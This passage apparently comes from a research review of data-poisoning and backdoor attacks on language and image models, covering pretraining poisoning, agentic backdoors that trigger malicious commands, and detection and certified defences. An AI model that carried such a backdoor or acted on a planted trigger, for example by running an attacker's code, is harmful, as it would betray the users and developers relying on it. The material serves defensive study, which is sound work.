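The largest model would have needed about 5,400 poisoned documents if the backdoor's success depended on their share of the training data. The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in training at every model size, after the models had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text to separate the effect of clean data from that of model size, and 250 poisoned documents still worked.

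An attacker doesn't need to plant more documents when the dataset is larger, which matches the fine-tuning results. This has worse consequences at pretraining because the dataset is much larger, and a bigger crawl gives the attacker more places to plant them.

The experiment doesn't show that a user of a finished chatbot would ever encounter the backdoor. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish output partly because they could measure it without fine-tuning the model first, and they say they didn't test whether such backdoors survive realistic post-training (the instruction tuning, preference training and safety training that follow pretraining). When they continued pretraining a poisoned Pythia model on clean text, the backdoor that made it answer in German gradually weakened. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, but with only three mixtures to compare, they draw no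 conclusion about why.

### What survives chatbot training

Zhang and colleagues did test whether poisoning survives later training, with smaller models and more poison. They pretrained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. The poison was simulated chats, which made up 0.1% of the tokens. Since an outside attacker wouldn't know the developer's chat format, the researchers copied the formats of five existing chatbots for the poison and used a different one for their own models. After pretraining, they fine-tuned the models on helpful and safe answers and applied DPO.

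| Attacker's aim | Trigger | Result after fine-tuning and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeat the private text in the prompt | Yes | Above 1 billion parameters, leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Favour a chosen product or false fact | No | A consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

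Three of the four effects therefore survived. Zhang and colleagues also tried lower poisoning rates for the gibberish attack. It worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and still clearly survived at 0.001%, which is a million tokens. That fits quite well with the other experiment, in which Souly and colleagues failed with 100 documents, or about 170,000 tokens, and succeeded with 420,000 tokens, although they measured the effect before any fine-tuning.

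The backdoor meant to defeat safety training did not survive it. In *Sleeper Agents*, backdoors persisted through safety training, but the researchers had planted them by fine-tuning just beforehand. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models had too little pretraining to learn to write a coherent harmful answer. The trigger still changed the output, often into broken text. Another possible reason is that safety training consists largely of harmful requests paired with refusals, so it acts directly on the behaviour the attacker wanted. Examples of German questions answered in English had a similar effect on Souly and colleagues' backdoor.

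The shift in preferences is less dramatic than it may sound. Zhang and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave to two prepared answers, one for each product, and did not measure how often it would recommend the favoured product unprompted. Graf and colleagues used the same kind of test on models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. With 0.1% poison, the pretrained models favoured the attacker's company 19 to 21 percentage points more often than clean ones. After instruction tuning, the gap was 7.4 points for the smallest model and 2.6 for the largest. The effect also shrank when they removed everything that made the poison look like a chat, and instruction tuning then erased it in the largest model.

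### From web text to an agent's command

A poisoned language model that can run commands on a computer could do much more damage than one that only produces gibberish or slanted opinions. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether poisoned web text alone could make such a model download and run a program from an attacker's server.

The researchers pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text, 0.1% of which was poison. They used only clean data in later training, which consisted of fine-tuning on general instructions, command-line tasks and safe answers, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The simulated attacker knew nothing about these later stages.

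The poison came in two forms. Demonstrations were fake conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the malicious command. Declarations were ordinary-looking technical documents that stated as fact that the command belonged with the trigger. Hu and colleagues also compared two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which would appear on that company's machines without the attacker doing anything more.

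The table gives the success rates for declarations at the end of all the training.

| Parameters | Company name in a file path | Rare symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These are not ordinary attack success rates. Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared at least once. If every prompt had the same chance p on each attempt, then

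1 − (1 − p)³² = 0.927

which gives p of about 8%. For the rare symbols, p would be about 0.35%. Chances probably differ between prompts, so the true average per attempt could be higher. Counting 32 attempts makes sense for an agent that meets the trigger again and again, since a single success can compromise the computer, but it makes the result look stronger next to the other figures in this field.

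The backdoor barely weakened during the clean training. With the file-path trigger, the largest model's attack success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rate was low right after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the chat format. The trigger also worked with file paths that were not in the poisoned data. The poisoned models never produced the malicious command on ordinary command-line requests, and they scored about the same as clean models on standard tests, so routine testing would not have exposed the backdoor.

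Demonstrations did much worse. In the largest model they reached 3.2% with the file-path trigger and 0.0% with the rare symbols. Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a way of responding, which clean chats can overwrite, while a declaration teaches something more like a belief, which clean chats never contradict. Defenders can filter out fake chat transcripts fairly easily, but the more effective declarations are harder to filter because they read like dull technical documentation.

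The attack's realism depends mostly on the amount of poison. Poisoning 0.1% of the data took 500,000 documents. At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would have to post comments on about 370 million pages to get that many into the data. Hu and colleagues tried less poison with the rare-symbol trigger in the largest model, training once at each rate. The attack's success rate fell from 20.0% with 0.1% poison to 0.8% with 0.01%, and was 1.4% with 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. The slight rise at the lowest rate is probably due to chance. The backdoor was therefore very weak, though still present, at the poison counts that an ordinary attacker could hope for. Hu and colleagues did not test the stronger file-path trigger with less poison, though that test would be more informative.

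All three models were trained on the same number of poisoned documents, yet the largest was by far the most vulnerable, which is worrying if the trend continues. Graf and colleagues found the opposite for preferences, which faded more in larger models. The two studies differ in the behaviour, the form of the poison, and whether there was a trigger, and their model sizes barely overlap. Neither gives much basis for predicting what would happen in a model a hundred times larger.

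Hu and colleagues list other gaps. The implanted action was one fixed command, so their study can't show whether an attacker could plant something more flexible, such as subtle security flaws suited to each program the agent edits. Many developers also add a stage of high-quality data between pretraining and fine-tuning, and nobody knows how this would affect the poison. There is still no published test of the combination that matters most, a few hundred web documents and a large model with full post-training. Hu and colleagues cite Souly and colleagues as evidence that poison survives fine-tuning and DPO, but that study didn't test this.

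### Reading the data

Zhang and colleagues note that companies often check their private fine-tuning data by hand, but that nobody can do this for a pretraining set. Checking 10,000 fine-tuning examples at a minute each would take about four working weeks. Reading the 260 billion tokens used to train Souly and colleagues' largest model would take about 1,500 years at 250 words a minute without stopping, and commercial developers use far more text.

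Developers therefore rely on automatic filters built mainly to improve quality. Graf and colleagues found that the filters passed 5.5% of pages with their adversarial comments and 7.2% of pages with the original comments, so they hardly distinguished between the two. Zhang and colleagues expect that filters could catch gibberish and perhaps harmful answers, but would mostly miss fluent English that promotes a product. Having a language model rewrite the web text before training has a similar weakness. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish attack but left about two thirds of the slanted claims.

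A filter may not stop an attack even if it misses only a small share of the poisoned documents. If the attack needs 250 of them to get through, the attacker has to plant 2,500 when the filter catches 90% and 25,000 when it catches 99%. Planting that many is hard for someone editing pages by hand but much easier for someone with automated accounts.

Controlling where the text comes from can be more useful. Graf and colleagues propose removing comments before training, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. For image datasets, the maintainer can publish a cryptographic hash of every image, a fingerprint that changes if the file does. Carlini and colleagues report that six of the ten datasets they studied added hashes after they warned the maintainers. However, checking images against their hashes also rejects an image that its owner has only resized.

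The scale of pretraining also makes poisoning harder to repair. A developer who finds poison in a fine-tuning set can delete it and fine-tune the pretrained model again. If the poison was in the pretraining data, the only sure remedy may be to pretrain the model from scratch, which is the most expensive part of building it.

Fine-tuning data can still be poisoned. A small dataset is safer only if someone reads it, and probably nobody reads many of the public datasets that developers download. Reading also doesn't help when no single example shows the implanted behaviour. Curation protects better against an outsider who adds a few hundred crude examples than against a vendor who controls the whole file.

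### Known cases

As of early December 2026, no public report establishes that an attacker has planted a backdoor in a deployed model by poisoning its pretraining or fine-tuning data. The evidence for both kinds of poisoning comes from researchers who poisoned their own models.

Carlini and colleagues looked for real expired-domain attacks by searching two image datasets for domains that had changed owner and whose images had also changed. They found one such domain in the smaller dataset, but it belonged to a company that resells domain names, which had replaced each image with an advertisement. They found none in LAION-400M. The search covered only this method of attack and only downloads up to August 2022.

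Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in the Microsoft security article *Trained to betray*, discuss how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models could make coding agents run an attacker's code. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports on another Microsoft project, in which researchers implanted a backdoor by editing fewer than ten of a finished model's neurons. Microsoft has not seen attackers use that technique. It involves no training data, so we can learn little about poisoning from it, but the defence Microsoft recommends shows another difference between poisoning at pretraining and tampering after release. Users are advised to compare a model's weights with those of the original, which can expose later tampering but not poison from pretraining, because the original would contain the backdoor too.

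Press coverage can make the danger sound more established than it is. Anand (2026) warns businesses about poisoning in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* and cites the 250-document result, which comes from a laboratory experiment on models that never became chatbots. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who hope to make real chatbots useless. That would be availability poisoning, which developers are likely to notice.

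The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none exists, because a well-made backdoor passes ordinary tests and few developers publish their training data for outsiders to search.

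## Finding corrupted labels and examples in the data

A developer can look for corrupted examples in the fine-tuning data. Automatic checks usually score every example, and the developer deletes the highest-scoring ones and trains on the rest. Some checks measure whether a label fits its input, while others search each class for a group of examples that doesn't belong there.

### Measuring whether a label fits

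Neighbour disagreement compares an example's label with the labels of similar examples. The developer converts every input into a vector in some model's feature space, finds the k closest vectors, and calculates

d = (number of the k neighbours with a different label) / k

Suppose an image labelled "deer" has 20 nearest neighbours, and 14 of them have a different label. Its score is 14/20, or 0.70, so a developer who deletes every image scoring above 0.5 will delete it.

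The check can work even when wrong labels are common. FLIP, which plants a backdoor by flipping labels alone, gives about a quarter of CIFAR-10's trucks a wrong label, usually "deer". If the flips are evenly spread, a flipped truck has about 5 other flipped trucks among its 20 neighbours and scores 0.75, while a correctly labelled truck scores 0.25. Flips that lie close together in feature space are harder to catch because more of their neighbours share the same wrong label.

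Another check measures the distance to class centres. The developer averages the vectors of all examples with the same label to get a centre for each class, then calculates

p = (similarity to the most similar centre) − (similarity to the centre of the labelled class)

An image labelled "deer" with a similarity of 0.8 to the truck centre and 0.5 to the deer centre scores 0.3, the difference between the two. An image that is closest to the centre of its own class scores zero. Wrong labels shift the centres, so the developer can drop the 20% of each class furthest from its centre and recalculate the centre.

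*Confident Learning* (2019) uses a classifier's predicted probabilities to estimate how often examples of one class carry the label of another. For each class, the developer averages the classifier's probability for that class over the examples labelled with it. If the average for "dog" is 0.8, an image labelled "cat" with a dog probability of 0.9 counts as a probable dog. The method was designed to find accidental labelling errors, but it can miss even these. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the errors the method flagged in CIFAR-10 did not match the ones people recognised.

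A developer who has already trained a model on the data can most easily check for corrupted examples by flagging those with the highest training loss. This works only until the model has learned the wrong labels too.

### Searching each class for a hidden group

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, treat a poisoned class as a mixture of a large clean group and a small poisoned one. The developer trains a network on the suspect data and takes the feature vectors R(x) of all examples with a given label. After subtracting their mean, the developer finds the direction v along which the vectors vary most. Each example then gets the score

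τ = ((R(x) − mean) · v)²

The developer assumes an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, deletes 1.5 times that many of the top-scoring examples from each class, and retrains the model from scratch.

Suppose that poison makes up a share ε of a class, and that Δ is the vector from the mean of the clean group to the mean of the poisoned one. The gap between the means adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance along Δ. If this is large enough, v points roughly from one group to the other. Tran and colleagues prove that the score then separates the groups almost completely, provided that

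‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where σ² is the most that either group varies in any direction. When ε is 5%, the means must be about 11σ apart, which adds 5.7σ² of variance. When ε is 1%, they must be about 24σ apart, so a small attack is harder to find than a large one.

In tests of one check that scores training images for signs of poisoning, 250 mislabelled images with a small, visible trigger made a network misclassify about 90% of triggered images. Deleting the top-scoring images and retraining brought that rate to within 1% of an unpoisoned network's. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tried the same check on poisoned images that looked clean and had plausible labels. Of the 800 images, 100 were poisoned, and the check flagged 135. For most pairs of classes, it caught none of the poisoned images, even though the researchers had specified which class to search.

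*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) relies on the idea that a poisoned network puts a truck image with the trigger and a real deer image in the same class for different reasons. Their activations in the last hidden layer should therefore differ. The developer compresses these activations to a few dimensions and splits those of each class into two clusters.

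Clustering alone doesn't show whether a class contains poison, because k-means, the usual algorithm, returns two clusters either way (*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, 2021). The developer therefore needs another measure, such as how cleanly the two clusters separate. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), sets of clean images often scored as high on that measure as sets containing triggered ones. This was a hard test because the backdoors had arisen in ordinary training rather than being planted.

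SPECTRE, a 2021 method, improves on spectral signatures by estimating how clean data in each class varies, using statistics that a few outliers can't distort much. It then rescales the vectors to even out that variation. Suppose clean vectors have a variance of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and poison adds 4 in the second. The first direction still has the greatest variance, 10 to 5, so spectral signatures would miss the poison. After rescaling, the variances are 1 and 5, and the poison stands out.

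SPECTRE doesn't always separate poisoned samples from clean ones. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it on an attack against training sets that had been compressed into a few synthetic images. SPECTRE worked on a dataset of house numbers but failed on CIFAR-10, even when it searched only the target class.

### How the detectors did against FLIP

Jha and colleagues tested three of these detectors against their own attack. The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10 with 1,500 flipped labels, after each detector had removed suspicious examples.

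| Trigger | No defence | Clustering (k-means) | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave pattern | 99.8% | 86.3% | 79.4% | 1.7% |
| Four corner patches | 99.9% | 96.4% | 98.3% | 3.4% |
| Three pixels | 29.9% | 30.4% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

With the wave pattern, SPECTRE also raised clean accuracy from 89.9% to 91.5%, because it removed wrong labels. Jha and colleagues recommend SPECTRE to anyone whose labels come from crowd workers or a teacher model. Two of FLIP's three inventors, Hayase and Oh, also helped develop SPECTRE, so an independent test was needed.

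### The 2026 label audit

Dey and Islam provided that test in 2026. They also asked whether these detectors struggle because they calculate the wrong thing or because they use the wrong feature space. To find out, they changed only the network that supplied the features and kept the flipped labels and the checks the same.

The checks were compared by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrongly labelled example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

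For the attack that makes a network classify dogs as cats, neighbour disagreement detected the flipped labels with an AUROC of 0.546 using the features of a network trained on those labels. The AUROC was 0.967 using the features of DINOv2, an image encoder pretrained without labels. Dey and Islam kept DINOv2 frozen, so the flipped labels did not affect its features.

Training a network to fit wrong labels hides them from methods that compare each example's label with those of its neighbours in feature space. At the start of training, a dog labelled "cat" lies among other dogs, most of which are labelled "dog". As the network learns to predict "cat" for that picture, its features move towards those of the cats. By the end, its neighbours are labelled "cat" too, so it gets a low score for label disagreement. A frozen encoder avoids this because its features don't change, so the picture stays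 among the dogs.

Dey and Islam ruled out another possible explanation, that features learned from labels are bad for this purpose, by training the same network on correct labels and using its features to check the flipped ones. This gave an AUROC of 0.995. A real defender couldn't do this, because anyone who has the correct labels doesn't need the check.

The table shows average precision for two of the checks. This is the share of flagged images that are mislabeled, averaged going down the ranked list. A random ranking would score about 0.03, because 3% of the labels are wrong.

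| Check and attack | Network trained on flipped labels | Frozen encoder, small | Frozen encoder, larger | Network trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours, truck→deer | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Neighbours, dog→cat | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Class centres, truck→deer | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Class centres, dog→cat | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

(The class centres are the trimmed version, which drops the outlying 20% of each class.)

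On dog→cat, the poisoned network's loss was better than its features for detecting flipped labels, but still poor, with an average precision of 0.10. To catch 90% of the flips by loss, a developer would have to delete 29,393 correctly labelled images, well over half the dataset. With the class-centre check on frozen features, they would have to delete 2,082 to catch the same share.

Features from a frozen encoder help checks that compare an example with its label, but they don't help every detector. For dog→cat, activation clustering within the target class had an AUROC of 0.903 on the poisoned network's features and only 0.122 on the frozen encoder's. Activation clustering relies on a group of examples that the network processes differently because it has learned the trigger. The frozen encoder hasn't learned the trigger, so its features don't contain such a group.

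### What happens after retraining

Dey and Islam then deleted the flagged images and trained the network again. Each result is an average over three training runs.

| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck→deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck→deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 0.97% |
| Truck→deer | Class centres, frozen features | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.20% |
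| Dog→cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog→cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog→cat | Class centres, frozen features | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

SPECTRE and the class-centre check both stop the truck attack, but SPECTRE deletes far more good data. To catch 90% of the flips, SPECTRE deleted 8,555 correctly labelled images, while the class-centre check deleted 69. SPECTRE's result against the attack is close to the 1.7% that Jha and colleagues published, so the version compared here works properly. Spectral signatures and activation clustering deleted about as many correctly labelled images as SPECTRE.

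SPECTRE deletes so many images because its scores are only comparable within a class and the defender doesn't know which class is poisoned, so it has to remove 20% of each of the ten classes. If the defender knew the target class, SPECTRE would catch 82.8% of the dog→cat flips and delete 1,739 good images, making it roughly as efficient as the class-centre check.

Neither defence fully stops the dog attack. Clean networks misclassify 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats, so the remaining 24.3% attack success is about 18 points above the baseline. The cars→trucks and cats→dogs attacks gave almost the same result, with 24.6% and 24.4% success after the class-centre check.

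Dey and Islam suggest a reason for the difference between pairs. They counted how many pictures of one class could carry the other class's label without most of their neighbours having a different label. They found no such trucks for the label "deer" but 265 such dogs for the label "cat". The count predicts only whether some of the attack survives, since the three other pairs had counts from 72 to 265 and nearly identical results. Of the 29 pairs with a count of zero, Dey and Islam tested only one.

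Passing all 50,000 images through the encoder for this check took about 8% as long as training the network once. SPECTRE needs a network trained on the suspect data before it can score anything, so checking and retraining takes two full training runs instead of 1.08.

### When a better score gives a worse model

A developer who chose a check by its AUROC could choose badly. In the comparison below, each check deleted 2,728 images from the dog→cat data.

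| Check on frozen features | AUROC | Average precision | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour similarity | 0.971 | 0.42 | 56.9% |
| Neighbour disagreement | 0.967 | 0.35 | 53.6% |
| Confident learning | 0.959 | 0.35 | 67.3% |
| Class centres, trimmed | 0.951 | 0.73 | 25.7% |
| Class centres, untrimmed | 0.951 | 0.67 | 23.0% |

(Neighbour similarity is a finer version of neighbour disagreement, which can take only 21 values when k is 20.)

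The checks with the lowest AUROC gave by far the safest models. AUROC measures the quality of the whole ranking, but a developer deletes only the images at the top. With 48,500 correctly labelled images, an AUROC of 0.967 means that an image with a flipped label has, on average, about 1,600 correctly labelled images ranked above it. A developer who deletes a few thousand images can therefore remove mostly correctly labelled ones.

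Average precision is a better guide because it gives more weight to the top of the list, although it doesn't rank the checks perfectly either. The trimmed version of the class-centre check found more flips than the untrimmed one but left the attack slightly more successful. That difference is small enough to be chance, since results for this check varied by about 2.5 points between training runs, but the gap between 67.3% and 25.7% is too large to be chance. The only reliable way to compare checks is to retrain the model and measure the attack, which researchers can do but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't.

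An attacker who knows which check a developer uses can choose flips that greatly weaken even the best one.

All of these results come from small image classifiers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with one working trigger and 3% of the labels flipped. CIFAR-10 is also easy for the encoder, DINOv2, which already classifies 96.3% of it correctly using nearest neighbours. The encoder might be much less useful on medical scans or satellite images.

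### Using a pretrained model's own features

The suspect labels have not affected the pretrained model's feature space. Before fine-tuning, the developer could pass all the data through that model, check each example's features against those of its neighbours or its class centre, and delete the examples that the check flags.

The audit comes close to testing this idea, since DINOv2 is a pretrained model. But the attacked network was a different one, trained only on CIFAR-10, and nobody fine-tuned DINOv2 on the labels that remained.

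For text, the evidence is indirect. A neighbour check can work only if triggered negative reviews lie near other negative reviews in the model's feature space, as they did early on when Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa. The results from Wan and colleagues are less encouraging, since ranking examples by loss found poison much less efficiently with T5 before fine-tuning than after two passes. However, their ranking used the model's predictions, which depend on how well it can already do the task, rather than distances in its feature space.

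Three problems would remain even if the features worked well. A downloaded model may already contain a backdoor, in which case its features aren't independent of the attacker. Clean-label poisoned examples are correctly labelled, so their labels match those of their neighbours. Many fine-tuning datasets have no classes, and two good answers to similar questions can be worded quite differently, so a developer would first have to define what it means for neighbouring answers to be inconsistent.

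### Checking text

When the trigger is a word, counting words can find it. Raghuram and colleagues calculate a score for every word w in a labelled dataset:

score = log [ P(w | suspected target class) / P(w | other classes) ]

Each probability is the word's share of all words in that part of the data. The developer takes the highest-scoring words, perhaps 100 of them, and inserts each into training examples from the other classes. If one word makes the fine-tuned model change most of its answers to the target class, that word is probably the trigger.

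They tested this on a small FLAN-T5 model, with correctly labelled poison in 5% of the positive film reviews. The trigger had the highest score of any word, 2.71, and the next word had 2.34. If these are natural logarithms, the trigger was about 15 times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, and the next word about 10 times. That gap isn't large, so the second step is necessary. The trigger also changed far more answers than any other candidate. With "negative" as the possible target class, there were no false alarms.

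Poisoned examples with wrong labels are harder to find by counting words. In one attack, 20 examples were enough for a perfect attack success rate, and a word that appears 20 extra times barely stands out. The developer then has to test a longer list of candidate words, as they would if the attacker varied the trigger with synonyms. Word counts would probably work well when the trigger is an unusual instruction that always comes with the same label, but not when it is a sentence structure or a writing style.

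A perplexity filter uses a language model to find text that doesn't read naturally. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln p over the words of a text, where p is the probability the model gives each word. Suppose a sentence has nine ordinary words, each with a probability of 0.1, and one out-of-place word with a probability of 0.00001. Its perplexity is about 25, and removing the odd word lowers it to 10 if the other probabilities stay the same. In a review of 100 words, the same odd word raises perplexity only from 10 to 11, which no filter on whole reviews would detect. A better filter deletes each word in turn and measures how much the perplexity falls.

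This should catch rare words and gibberish, but it is unlikely to catch fluent poisoned examples, such as a normal question about a politician paired with a slanted answer.

Filtering by loss removes good data and can still leave too much poison behind. Wan and colleagues had about 5,000 training examples, of which 100 were poisoned. The filter worked best after two training passes, but removing 50 of the poisoned examples still meant deleting about 265 good ones. The remaining 50 could still be enough for a backdoor, because Souly and colleagues needed only about 30 to 100 poisoned examples for simple behaviours. Loss filters also mostly failed on poisoned preference pairs. Trim-K ranks such pairs by how much damage flipping their labels could do.

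A language model can also read the examples and flag suspicious ones. False alarms do little harm if they remove only a small share of the clean data. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, and that the model flags 95% of the poisoned examples and 1% of the clean ones. A developer who deleted every flagged example would remove 95 poisoned examples and 999 clean ones. More than nine in ten deletions would be mistakes, but the dataset would shrink by only about 1%, and the five remaining poisoned examples would probably have no effect. If the attacker had planted 2,000 poisoned examples, however, the same filter would leave 100.

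Detection rates depend on how much each poisoned example reveals about the attack. In tests by Draganov and colleagues, language models given a full description of the attack caught all of the poisoned examples in one case and at most 6% in another, where no single example showed the implanted preference.

Methods that search for a hidden group also apply to language and code models. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts spectral signatures to code models. Every attack it considers succeeded on 100% of triggered inputs, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

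A clean dataset doesn't guarantee a clean model, because checking the fine-tuning data can't reveal a backdoor that came with the downloaded weights. Li and colleagues paired attacks and defences from before, during and after fine-tuning, and found that a defence designed for one stage rarely stopped attacks from another.

### Guarantees against label flips

A certified defence comes with a proof that a given number of flipped labels can't change a particular prediction, but it doesn't identify which labels were flipped.

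Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, get this guarantee by adding random errors to the labels. Imagine training a huge number of classifiers on the same examples with two classes, each time flipping every label with probability q, and then letting them vote. If nearly all of them agree despite the random flips, a few deliberate flips can't change the winner. With p as the winner's share of the vote, the number of flips the prediction can withstand is at least

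r = ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) · ln(q / (1 − q)))

rounded down. If 99.9% of the classifiers agree, r is 1 when q is 0.1 and 34 when q is 0.4. More random flips therefore give a stronger guarantee for the same vote. But classifiers trained on noisier labels agree less often and make more mistakes, so the developer has to find a compromise. (Rosenfeld and colleagues also derive a tighter bound that roughly doubles the number of flips.)

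Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid training all those classifiers by using a linear classifier on fixed features. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, so they can calculate a lower limit on p directly. The features must not depend on the suspect labels. To distinguish dogs from fish, they took features from a network pretrained on ImageNet with every dog and fish removed. Their 2020 work applies the same principle as the 2026 audit.

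That task has 1,800 training images, and flipping 23 labels was enough to change an undefended classifier's answer on more than 99% of test images, with a different set of flips for each image. The certified classifier was correct on 81.3% of test images and provably stayed correct on them under any 23 flips. On CIFAR-10, half of the test images were correctly classified and certified against 175 flips.

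The guarantee reduces accuracy. The certified classifier told handwritten 1s from 7s correctly 94.5% of the time, compared with 99.1% for an undefended network. Its accuracy was about 79% on a standard collection of film reviews, where the small FLAN-T5 models of Raghuram and colleagues scored 87% to 92%. Much of that gap probably comes from the certified classifier's simple features, which were averages of pretrained word vectors.

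Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, use voting differently. They divide the labelled examples into groups, train one classifier on each group, and take the most popular answer. Each example belongs to only one group, so a flipped label can change at most one vote. If 700 of 1,000 classifiers vote "truck" and 200 vote "deer", 249 flipped labels could at worst narrow the vote to 451 to 449, and "truck" would still win.

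Small groups give each classifier very little to learn from. If the attacker can change only labels, all the classifiers can share features learned without labels from the whole set of images, which helps a lot. The table shows results on CIFAR-10. "Flips" and "examples" are the numbers of each that the defence can withstand for at least half of the test images.

| Groups | Flips | Accuracy | Inserted or deleted examples | Accuracy |
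|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 90.9% | 9 | 70.2% |
| 250 | 124 | 90.3% | 5 | 55.7% |
| 1,000 | 392 | 89.0% | None | 44.5% |

For label flips, the loss of accuracy and the added training time are modest. With 1,000 groups, each classifier is trained on only 50 labels, but their combined predictions are right 89.0% of the time. Training the classifiers one after another would take about five and a half hours on one graphics processor, not counting the shared features, though a developer can train many at once.

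The protection against inserted examples is too weak to be useful here. It tolerates at most nine insertions, and altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that voting also protects against backdoors, as long as the trigger doesn't fool a model trained on clean data. But Levine and Feizi measured their guarantees on ordinary images, and votes on triggered images may be closer. Even 392 flips is well below the 1,000 to 1,500 that FLIP used for its strongest results, although its corner-patch trigger needed only 300.

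*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later improved the method by training each classifier on several smaller groups that overlap with those of other classifiers. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that voting may be within a constant factor of the best possible defence, if its conjecture is true and the classifiers learn from as few examples as possible. Pretrained models suit this approach because they need relatively few labels to learn a new task.

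For a fine-tuned language model, voting would still take a lot of compute. A vote among k models can never withstand more than k/2 changes, so protection against 100 poisoned examples would require at least 200 separately fine-tuned models, all of which must run on every request. Voting also requires a fixed set of answers, so it suits a spam filter but not a chatbot, whose models would rarely produce identical text.

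## Testing a fine-tuned model for a hidden trigger

People who download a fine-tuned model rarely get its training data, so they usually have to test the model itself. Some testers can only send it prompts and read the replies. Others can also inspect its weights, and a few have the original model it was fine-tuned from.

A tester can try to find out whether a model has a backdoor, or try to recover the trigger. Knowing whether there is a backdoor is enough for someone who can choose another model. Recovering the trigger is more useful, because the tester can insert it into ordinary prompts and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

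### How often an alarm is right

Nobody knows what share of public models contain a backdoor, but it is probably small. Suppose it is 1 in 1,000 and a test flags 90% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 models, 100 have a backdoor and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean models.

share of alarms that are right = 90 / (90 + 4,995) = 1.8%

A pass is more reliable than an alarm, since only about 1 in 9,500 models that pass has a backdoor. For at least half of the alarms to be correct, the test could flag no more than about 0.09% of clean models. To show that a test is this accurate, researchers would have to run it on more than 3,000 clean models without a false alarm, but published evaluations are usually much smaller.

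A second test on the flagged models helps. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent of the first test's, about 24% of the models that both tests flag have a backdoor. But two detectors may well make the same mistakes, because both could flag the same unusual clean model.

### Feeding a model its own replies

A tester who can only read replies could repeatedly ask ordinary questions and hope that a reply reveals the backdoor. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) compared this with "self-feeding", in which the tester sends each reply back to the model as the next prompt.

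Researchers fine-tuned six models with 3 billion to 15 billion parameters to respond to certain requests, such as one for login credentials, by naming a type of attack. They then gave each model 20 ordinary prompts and fed its output back to it for up to ten steps. Of the 120 resulting chains, 23 (19.2%) exposed the backdoor, in five of the six models. Repeating the same prompt ten times exposed it in one of the 120 combinations of model and prompt. Two of 120 self-feeding chains on clean models gave false alarms, so 23 of the 25 alarms (92.0%) were correct.

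That figure is for single chains, in a test where half the models had a backdoor, but a tester has to judge whole models. If one suspicious chain is enough to reject a model, the test caught five of the six backdoored models and wrongly rejected one of the six clean ones, Llama 3.2. Both false alarms came from that model, when it happened to write about surveillance. The only chain flagged from the backdoored version of Llama was also flagged for surveillance, so that may have been a coincidence too.

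Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms and still caught five models, but Hasan and Hossain found this cutoff by looking at the results.

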